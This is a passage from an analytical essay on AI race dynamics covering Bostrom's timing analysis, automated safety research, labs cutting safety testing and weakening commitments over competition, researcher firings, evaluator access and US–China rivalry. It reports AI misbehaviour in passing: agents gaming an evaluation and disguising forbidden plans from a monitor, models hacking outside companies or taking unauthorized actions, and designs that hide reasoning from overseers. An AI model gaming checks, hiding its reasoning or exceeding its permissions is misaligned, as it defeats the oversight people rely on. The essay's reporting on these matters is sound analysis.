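Bostrom also leaves out future generations. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyze which timing minimizes the risk to humanity's survival, but left this out to keep the paper from getting even longer. If future generations count, a few more years of waiting matter very little compared with extinction. He showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

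The statistician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom concludes that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they are more likely to die while they wait. But Häggström, who was 58 when he replied, worries that the race will kill him before he is 65. His description of the paper is a little unfair, since Bostrom recommends a pause near the end and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

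Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways an actual pause could go wrong that a formula does not capture. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or to armies if the rules exempt them. The authority that enforces the pause might become oppressive. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Gan's plan to do safety work first depends on the same growth in computing, which lets the company follow its original schedule a year late while still spending most of its computing on safety. The stored-up computing is useful as long as the rules continue to restrain the company after the pause, but it becomes dangerous if they lapse.

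### Can AI do the safety work quickly?

A builder could hurry and still be careful if AI systems did the safety work fast enough. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery of users and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model, using a single chip for about half an hour, and built on one another's results.

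The agents reduced all ten failures without much damage to the models' other abilities. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

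In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised that model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the 72% of the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This experiment is more relevant to the race because builders hope each generation of AI can help align the next. But the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so a high score is weak evidence about other failures.

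Monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In most of them, agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In a few, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reported results include none of these methods, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Agents seem much weaker when they can't test whether they are right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 points, so even the best result might be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models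 at other tasks, scored near 50%.

The test may also make the researchers look better at judging than they are. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Before discussion and filtering, agreement among the researchers was only 53%, so people find it hard to judge safety research too. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

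*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness in AI research more generally. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that human researchers later published. When experts rated a selection without knowing who had written what, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer in a hurry may notice the presentation first and overrate the proposals.

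Quick automated work could even make a builder less safe if nobody catches its mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks where human approval does not show that an answer is correct. If agents make the same mistake throughout their work and people approve it, the builder may deploy a misaligned system, believing that the research has shown it to be safe. Agents might produce a thousand safety results in a week, but someone would still have to find out which ones are wrong, and a builder racing a rival has a strong reason not to wait.

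## Have developers cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

The best-documented case of a developer rushing safety testing is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Testers squeezed their work into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Staff had received invitations to the launch party before testing began.

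OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. Both sides agree that the tests took a week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. Nobody in the story attributes the schedule to competition. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition may have influenced the date, but a company with no competitors might also refuse to move a launch date.

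### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the new schedule "reckless", and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI responded that it had automated many tests and ran them on nearly final versions of its models.

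That defense is partly convincing. Going from six months to one week cuts testing time by about 96%, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing, because automated tests can run at the same time. But they are a poor substitute for an expert who spends weeks trying to get a model to show a dangerous ability. A last round of training can also add abilities that tests on the earlier version could not have detected.

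GPT-4 also comes closest to a case without rivals, because no competitor was selling anything comparable when OpenAI finished training it in August 2022. The comparison therefore fits the theory that competition shortens testing. But between the two dates OpenAI also gained better testing tools and far more customers, and began releasing models more often. These changes may also have affected how long testing took.

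Google and xAI have released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card (a document describing a model and its tests) about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. The companies may have tested both models before release, but outsiders could not check until people were already using them. Google was also slow to disclose an accident. In September 2026, it acknowledged that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These cases do not show that competition caused the delays.

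In a 2026 memo quoted by WIRED, OpenAI executive Mark Chen told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

OpenAI has also repeatedly broken up its safety teams. It announced the Superalignment team in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of its computing power, dissolved it in May 2024, and has since disbanded two other teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the Preparedness team had been disbanded too. OpenAI denied this, TNW reports, and said that leaders for each area of risk still reported to its head of safety. Reorganizing teams doesn't necessarily reduce safety work. To tell whether it did, one would have to know how many people and how much computing power were devoted to safety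 before and after.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Companies' written rules are better evidence of motive, because some of them mention rivals explicitly. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the news that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and still keep the more protective safeguards.

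The clause is based on an argument about marginal risk. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, guarding a second model prevents little harm. This argument is reasonable for misuse but not for loss of control, where a rival's carelessness doesn't justify a developer's own because each machine is a separate danger. If two machines each have an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%.

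Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to do this alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

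This is the clearest link between rivalry and weaker safety commitments, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason. But the company weakened a promise, and since it had not announced a pause under the old rule, nobody knows whether it would have kept that promise when doing so became expensive. An earlier promise, made in 2023, had not lasted. Anthropic had said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having done everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a later revision had made the 2023 text outdated.

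The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies cited conditions that depend on competitors. A single reckless company can lower the standard for every developer if each is allowed to match the least careful one.

A rule can also lose force without anyone mentioning a rival. The 2024 rule in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) barred the company from further developing a model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The two ratings are not quite equivalent, because the old one took safeguards into account, while the current framework rates the ability itself and then calls for safeguards. Even so, I doubt many readers of the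 2024 rule expected a model with that label to reach customers two years later.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute is relevant to the race because it began with a trade secret. Current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they act, and investigators relied on that reasoning to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Over the summer, staff at several companies discussed designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Such models might be more capable but would be harder to monitor.

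Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to pursue such designs. He says that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. On September 1 The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

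OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what they have described, but it has not said publicly what else the breach involved. In a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

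The researchers deny leaking anything. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak says OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email. By Wang's account, OpenAI had ignored a request to remove that access, and Wang opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. In their letter, the three say they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

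Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI's description would fit anything from a pretext for removing whistleblowers to an offense that left it no choice. Competition plays a part either way. By OpenAI's account, it lost three safety researchers while protecting designs that are valuable largely because rivals don't have them, while by the researchers' account, it removed people who opposed a design that would help it compete. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. This is hard to check because frightened employees are unlikely to say so in public.

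### Letting outsiders in

The same secrets limit what outside evaluators can see. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-like access in September, but they have carried out those promises differently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced in October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* covers Apollo's terms in the most detail.

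| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Staff should share information, except on subjects such as architecture | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must join in before substantive talks with others |
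| Publishing | No company veto on findings; METR can publicly question redactions | No redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable; claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the four groups assessing OpenAI can read its internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's program is a real concession but falls short of what Altman promised.

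Anthropic's terms are better, but they keep architecture off limits because a leak would help rivals. This is an important gap because architecture determines whether people will be able to read the next model's reasoning. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, and both companies choose their own evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason not to offend the companies.

### What restraint has cost

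OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold in August while it studied misalignment, and its extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, according to Heath (2026). It also delayed Astra that month because of what hackers might do with it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), though only for about four weeks. Anthropic paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

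These pauses are weak evidence that a company can hold back alone without losing too much ground to rivals. Both leading companies were dealing with accidents at about the same time, so neither was leaving the other free to pull ahead, and each had reason to fear a worse accident.

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Some of this work also helps Anthropic commercially, since preventing thieves from copying a model helps preserve a lead over rivals.

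A six-week delay is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, the delay leaves a company with about 79% of the capability it would otherwise have had. If capability doubled every month, the company would have 38%. But the loss would appear only when the postponed model was due for release, so nobody can observe it yet.

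Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is limited, because the company has continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Amodei calls the delays "costly". Anthropic's market value fell from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, but AI shares were falling generally, so the drop is weak evidence of what the delays cost the company.

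In September, Infobae complained that the only thing Anthropic had committed to do alone was let itself be watched, and that slowing down always depended on others. The November delay partly answers that complaint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down. The delay qualifies that claim, since a company evidently can slow down alone for a few weeks, but it doesn't show that one could do so for a year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

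### What outsiders can measure

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most systematic independent comparison. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas against fixed standards, each using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

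Between the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard and this one, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba stayed where they were. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. More grades fell than rose, as one would expect if competition were weakening safety work. But the changes are small, and the experts graded policies and disclosures as well as results.

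The index has other limits. Its evidence ends on June 3, before the Hugging Face attack and the companies' responses to it. Companies that publish more give the graders more to reward, so one that tests thoroughly in private may score badly. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and several of its graders have publicly called for it too, although that doesn't make the grades wrong. Most importantly, the index can show that a company's practices are poor, but not whether pressure from rivals is the cause.

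Isolating the effect of rivals would require observing the same company with and without them, as an experimenter could do with players in a laboratory race. A more practical test would check whether a company spent less time testing a model than it had planned when a competitor announced a launch. Companies have those records but seldom publish them. Outsiders learn about cuts mainly from unhappy employees and about restraint mainly from chief executives, and neither group reports a representative sample. OpenAI may appear in so many stories of cuts partly because so many of its safety staff have left and talked. The lack of similar stories from xAI is not reassuring, because the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

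## Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

A company that slows down risks losing ground to its competitors, and people make the same argument about countries. American officials and company heads usually name China as the rival. They have said much more about what a Chinese victory would mean than about whether anyone in China is trying to win.

### The American case for racing

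Aschenbrenner made the case most fully in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner military dominance, and thought Chinese leaders would put enormous resources into AI once they understood this. He thought China had a real chance of winning because it builds power plants faster than the United States and its spies could steal algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He believed a Chinese victory might make dictatorship permanent.

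He also argued that a lead makes everyone safer. A builder can stop to fix a dangerous fault if its rival is two years behind, but not if the gap is two months. The United States could therefore "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). This is probably the best argument for racing, because it should appeal even to people who fear the machine more than they fear China. Armstrong and colleagues' race model partly supports it. In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

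Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan would work. China might attack before the United States had its superintelligence, or refuse the safety regime afterwards. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in Washington. And nothing obliges the winner to use its lead for safety work, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. This last objection seems the most damaging, because a lead makes people safer only if its holder gives some of it up. American models have also been only about seven months ahead on average, so there is not much lead to give up.

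In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On September 8 he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China took a clear lead in the technology (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He indicated that even the large American defense budget would not protect the country in that case.

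If the stakes are that high, a modest suspicion that China is racing is enough to justify racing too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control of the machine, and that China would certainly win if it raced while the United States held back. Suppose also that the United States would win if it raced, but that its haste would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Racing is then the better bet whenever the chance that China is racing exceeds 20%.

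Amodei accepts part of this argument. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. If those projects avoided an alignment failure, he says, China could dominate democracies militarily. He concludes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Bauschard complains that Amodei describes AI as hard to control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient instrument of the state when he writes about China. That is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions the alignment risk before the military one. But the two dangers call for different policies. Americans should want to share their safety research with Chinese developers if Chinese machines are likely to escape control, but sharing it could strengthen a rival if the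 machines will obey.

President Trump's best-known remark on the subject is harder to interpret. On September 29 he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. According to the news agency IANS, he had that day ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Two weeks earlier he had posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*. So he may have been repeating the earlier claim with the new term, without meaning superintelligence in the strict sense.

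President Trump's advisers have disagreed about what winning the AI race would mean. For David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, it meant that the world would run on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes two ways to win, either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. The choice of goal affects export policy, because selling advanced chips to China helps spread American technology but also helps Chinese developers build stronger models. The administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions, which makes sense if the goal is to win customers but very little sense if it is to reach superintelligence first.

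### What Chinese officials plan

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of a race to that plan. But the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, focuses on getting industries to use AI, boosting the economy and coping with demographic change. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does say, cautiously, that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so officials may not mean by it what an American reader would assume.

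The Chinese government's actions fit these plans. It has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

Still, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) described Chinese leaders as "acutely concerned with falling further behind the United States" and pushing hard to catch up. Until it draws level, a country that only wants to catch up behaves much like one that wants to win, so China's behavior so far is weak evidence of what it would do after catching up. Published plans also cannot rule out a secret project. Congress funded the Manhattan Project without most of its members knowing about it. A secret Chinese project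 would, however, need many advanced chips, which Chinese developers are short of.

Officials in Beijing also take loss of control seriously enough to write rules about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, whose drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In September 2026 the government released a third version, warning that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Rules issued in May require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", as NDTV's *Explained* reports.

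The Chinese government can also make companies wait. In 2023, companies there held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. The delay shows that a Chinese company's ambition is not enough to make a national race. But the rules dealt largely with what chatbots may say, so the delay doesn't show that Beijing would hold back a powerful model for fear of losing control of it.

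### What Chinese companies want

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence at the company's annual cloud conference, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu called AGI only the beginning. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they are pursuing AGI.

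Publishing a roadmap takes little commitment, though, and Alibaba sells the computing power that developing superintelligence would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

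American chip controls make it harder to say what Chinese companies would do with more computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It now has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House figure cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Chinese developers have responded by using their limited computing power more efficiently. By one company's measurements, some of their models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the American cost. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would not make sense for Chinese labs to put all their resources into scale when they have fewer chips and less capital.

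Chinese developers may emphasize efficiency and practical use because they prefer to, or because they can't get enough chips to do otherwise. Supporters of the export controls could reasonably say that China is not racing because the controls work. Critics reply that the effect may not last. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that the controls may hasten the day when China makes its own high-end chips and the United States has nothing left to withhold. Much of the disagreement about chips comes from different expectations about timing, since this risk matters less to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years than to someone who expects it to take more than a decade.

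Evidence from September 2026 suggests that Chinese companies are chasing American ones. US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens (small units of text) from American models, potentially with the Chinese government's knowledge. Such copying helps a company catch up but is a poor way to take the lead, because the leader has no better model to copy. Eric Xu of Huawei said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can feel the risks Americans talk about, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes AI chips, so he had a commercial reason to recommend speed.

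### "Cold War playbook"

Chinese commentators responded angrily when Amodei proposed slowing down. On September 13 Global Times, a nationalist newspaper run by the Communist Party, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The next day China Daily called similar statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play", and a foreign ministry spokesman criticized "fearmongering". CNA reports all three reactions.

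The accusation had some basis. Amodei's plan includes tighter chip controls and an end to Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers, and he believes such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In May Anthropic had published a paper urging tougher measures from Washington, with a scenario in which the United States leads by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, complained that the company could have called for dialogue instead. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that Americans would slow down a little if China slowed down more.

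Two months after a Global Times editorial treated the fear of superintelligence as an American pretext, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, took the danger much more seriously. 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

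The two articles are closer than this suggests. Qing Yuan also attacks "certain countries" for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and never proposes slowing down. The essay recommends that countries first build trust by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave superintelligence until much later. *Qiushi*'s website had published a similar argument in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), called the danger real and blamed American neglect of safety, but insisted that people must keep developing AI while they govern it.

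The November essay still matters, because officials can learn from a theory journal which views are safe to hold. A shorter version, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), appeared on the journal's website on November 27. Its editors kept the warning about human survival but left out the complaint about export controls. The essay is not policy, however, and in the rules they have written so far, Chinese officials ask developers to make their systems controllable but do not limit how capable a system may become.

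Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence and that the Chinese government wants to catch up with the United States in AI, but there is little sign that the government is racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who calls the story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and says that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

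### How belief in a race can start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave had already argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who think they are in a race skip precautions and stop cooperating with the other side. The other side sees them hurrying and hurries too, which seems to prove the first side right. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their warning, arguing that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue less likely. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

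This undermines the earlier calculation, which treated the chance that China is racing as fixed. Suppose American racing would bring China into a close race, and haste on both sides would add 50 percentage points to the chance of losing control instead of 20. Racing is then the better bet only if the chance that China would have raced anyway is above 50%.

American companies have helped to spread the belief. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could keep up only with billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians use the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*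 (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

People who have a commercial interest in talk of a race may still be right about it, and Chinese models have improved enormously since 2017. But it matters more whether that talk has changed what people in China do. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, one participant said that the first line of the new American AI plan, which announces a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster set conditions for talks, saying Washington first had to prove that American companies were subject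 to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

These examples suggest that talk of a race makes cooperation harder, but they don't show that it has persuaded Beijing to pursue superintelligence. American products may influence Beijing more than American speeches do. China's minister of state security warned in September that Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. A government that believes this has a reason to want a similar system of its own.

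### The German bomb

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project is a strange model for winning a race, because Germany, the opponent, had dropped out.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium could make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. The fear was reasonable, since German physicists had begun working on uranium that spring. The US Army took charge of the American project in 1942. That same year, German officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept their effort small. The Americans did not learn that Germany was nowhere near a bomb until November 1944, when scientists following the Allied armies read captured papers in Strasbourg.

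Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the reason for the work had gone. He was the only scientist there who left for that reason, and the Manhattan Project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb in July and in August dropped two on Japan, which had no serious bomb project.

The Allied effort to build an atomic bomb also created a rival where there had been none. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Stalin started a small project, made it a top priority after Hiroshima, and had a bomb by August 1949.

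The comparison with AI holds best on momentum. American AI companies compete mainly with one another, so they would probably carry on if Chinese developers gave up. The comparison is weaker on secrecy. In 1942 the Americans were at war and could see almost nothing of the German project, whereas Chinese developers publish their methods, sell their models abroad and often let anyone download them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is not yet as secret as the nuclear arms race was. A secret American program of the kind the commission proposed might change that, and officials in Beijing could infer from the silence, as Flyorov did, that such a program exists. The comparison fails on control, because nobody had to worry that the bomb would pursue aims of its own.

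### The missile gap

The Soviet Union really was competing with the United States in the late 1950s, but the "missile gap" that Americans feared did not exist. After Khrushchev's boasts and the launch of Sputnik, US intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. In September 1961, analysts used satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four.

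The United States kept building anyway, and had just over 1,000 land-based long-range missiles by 1967. Khrushchev, who knew how far behind the Soviet Union was, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. This was the gap Kennedy had warned about, and American fear of it had helped to cause it.

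The analysts of 1958 estimated what Soviet factories could produce and treated this as a guide to what they would produce. People who infer from China's engineers and power plants that it must be racing to superintelligence similarly treat capacity as evidence of intent. In both cases, some of those who spread the alarm stood to gain from it. The US Air Force wanted more missiles, and AI companies want government money and lighter regulation.

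But China's AI capability is real. The Soviet Union had four missiles when Americans feared hundreds, while a Chinese model ranked third in the world in July 2026. Trump also says that the United States is leading, whereas Kennedy said it was behind. An error about AI would be harder to correct because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a secret model.

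The argument over whether China is racing to superintelligence is mostly about its leaders' aims, so it is harder to settle than the missile gap argument of 1961, which was about numbers of missiles and could be settled with satellite photographs. The leaders' aims could also change quickly if they came to agree with Trump that there will be no second place.

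## When is holding back in a rival's own interest?

Even if leaders in Washington and Beijing both believed that the first country to build a superintelligent machine would take everything, racing might not be in either country's interest, because the winner would still have to control the machine. Whether a country should race depends on how it weighs the benefits of winning against the risk of losing control, and on what it expects its rival to do.

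### Two dilemmas

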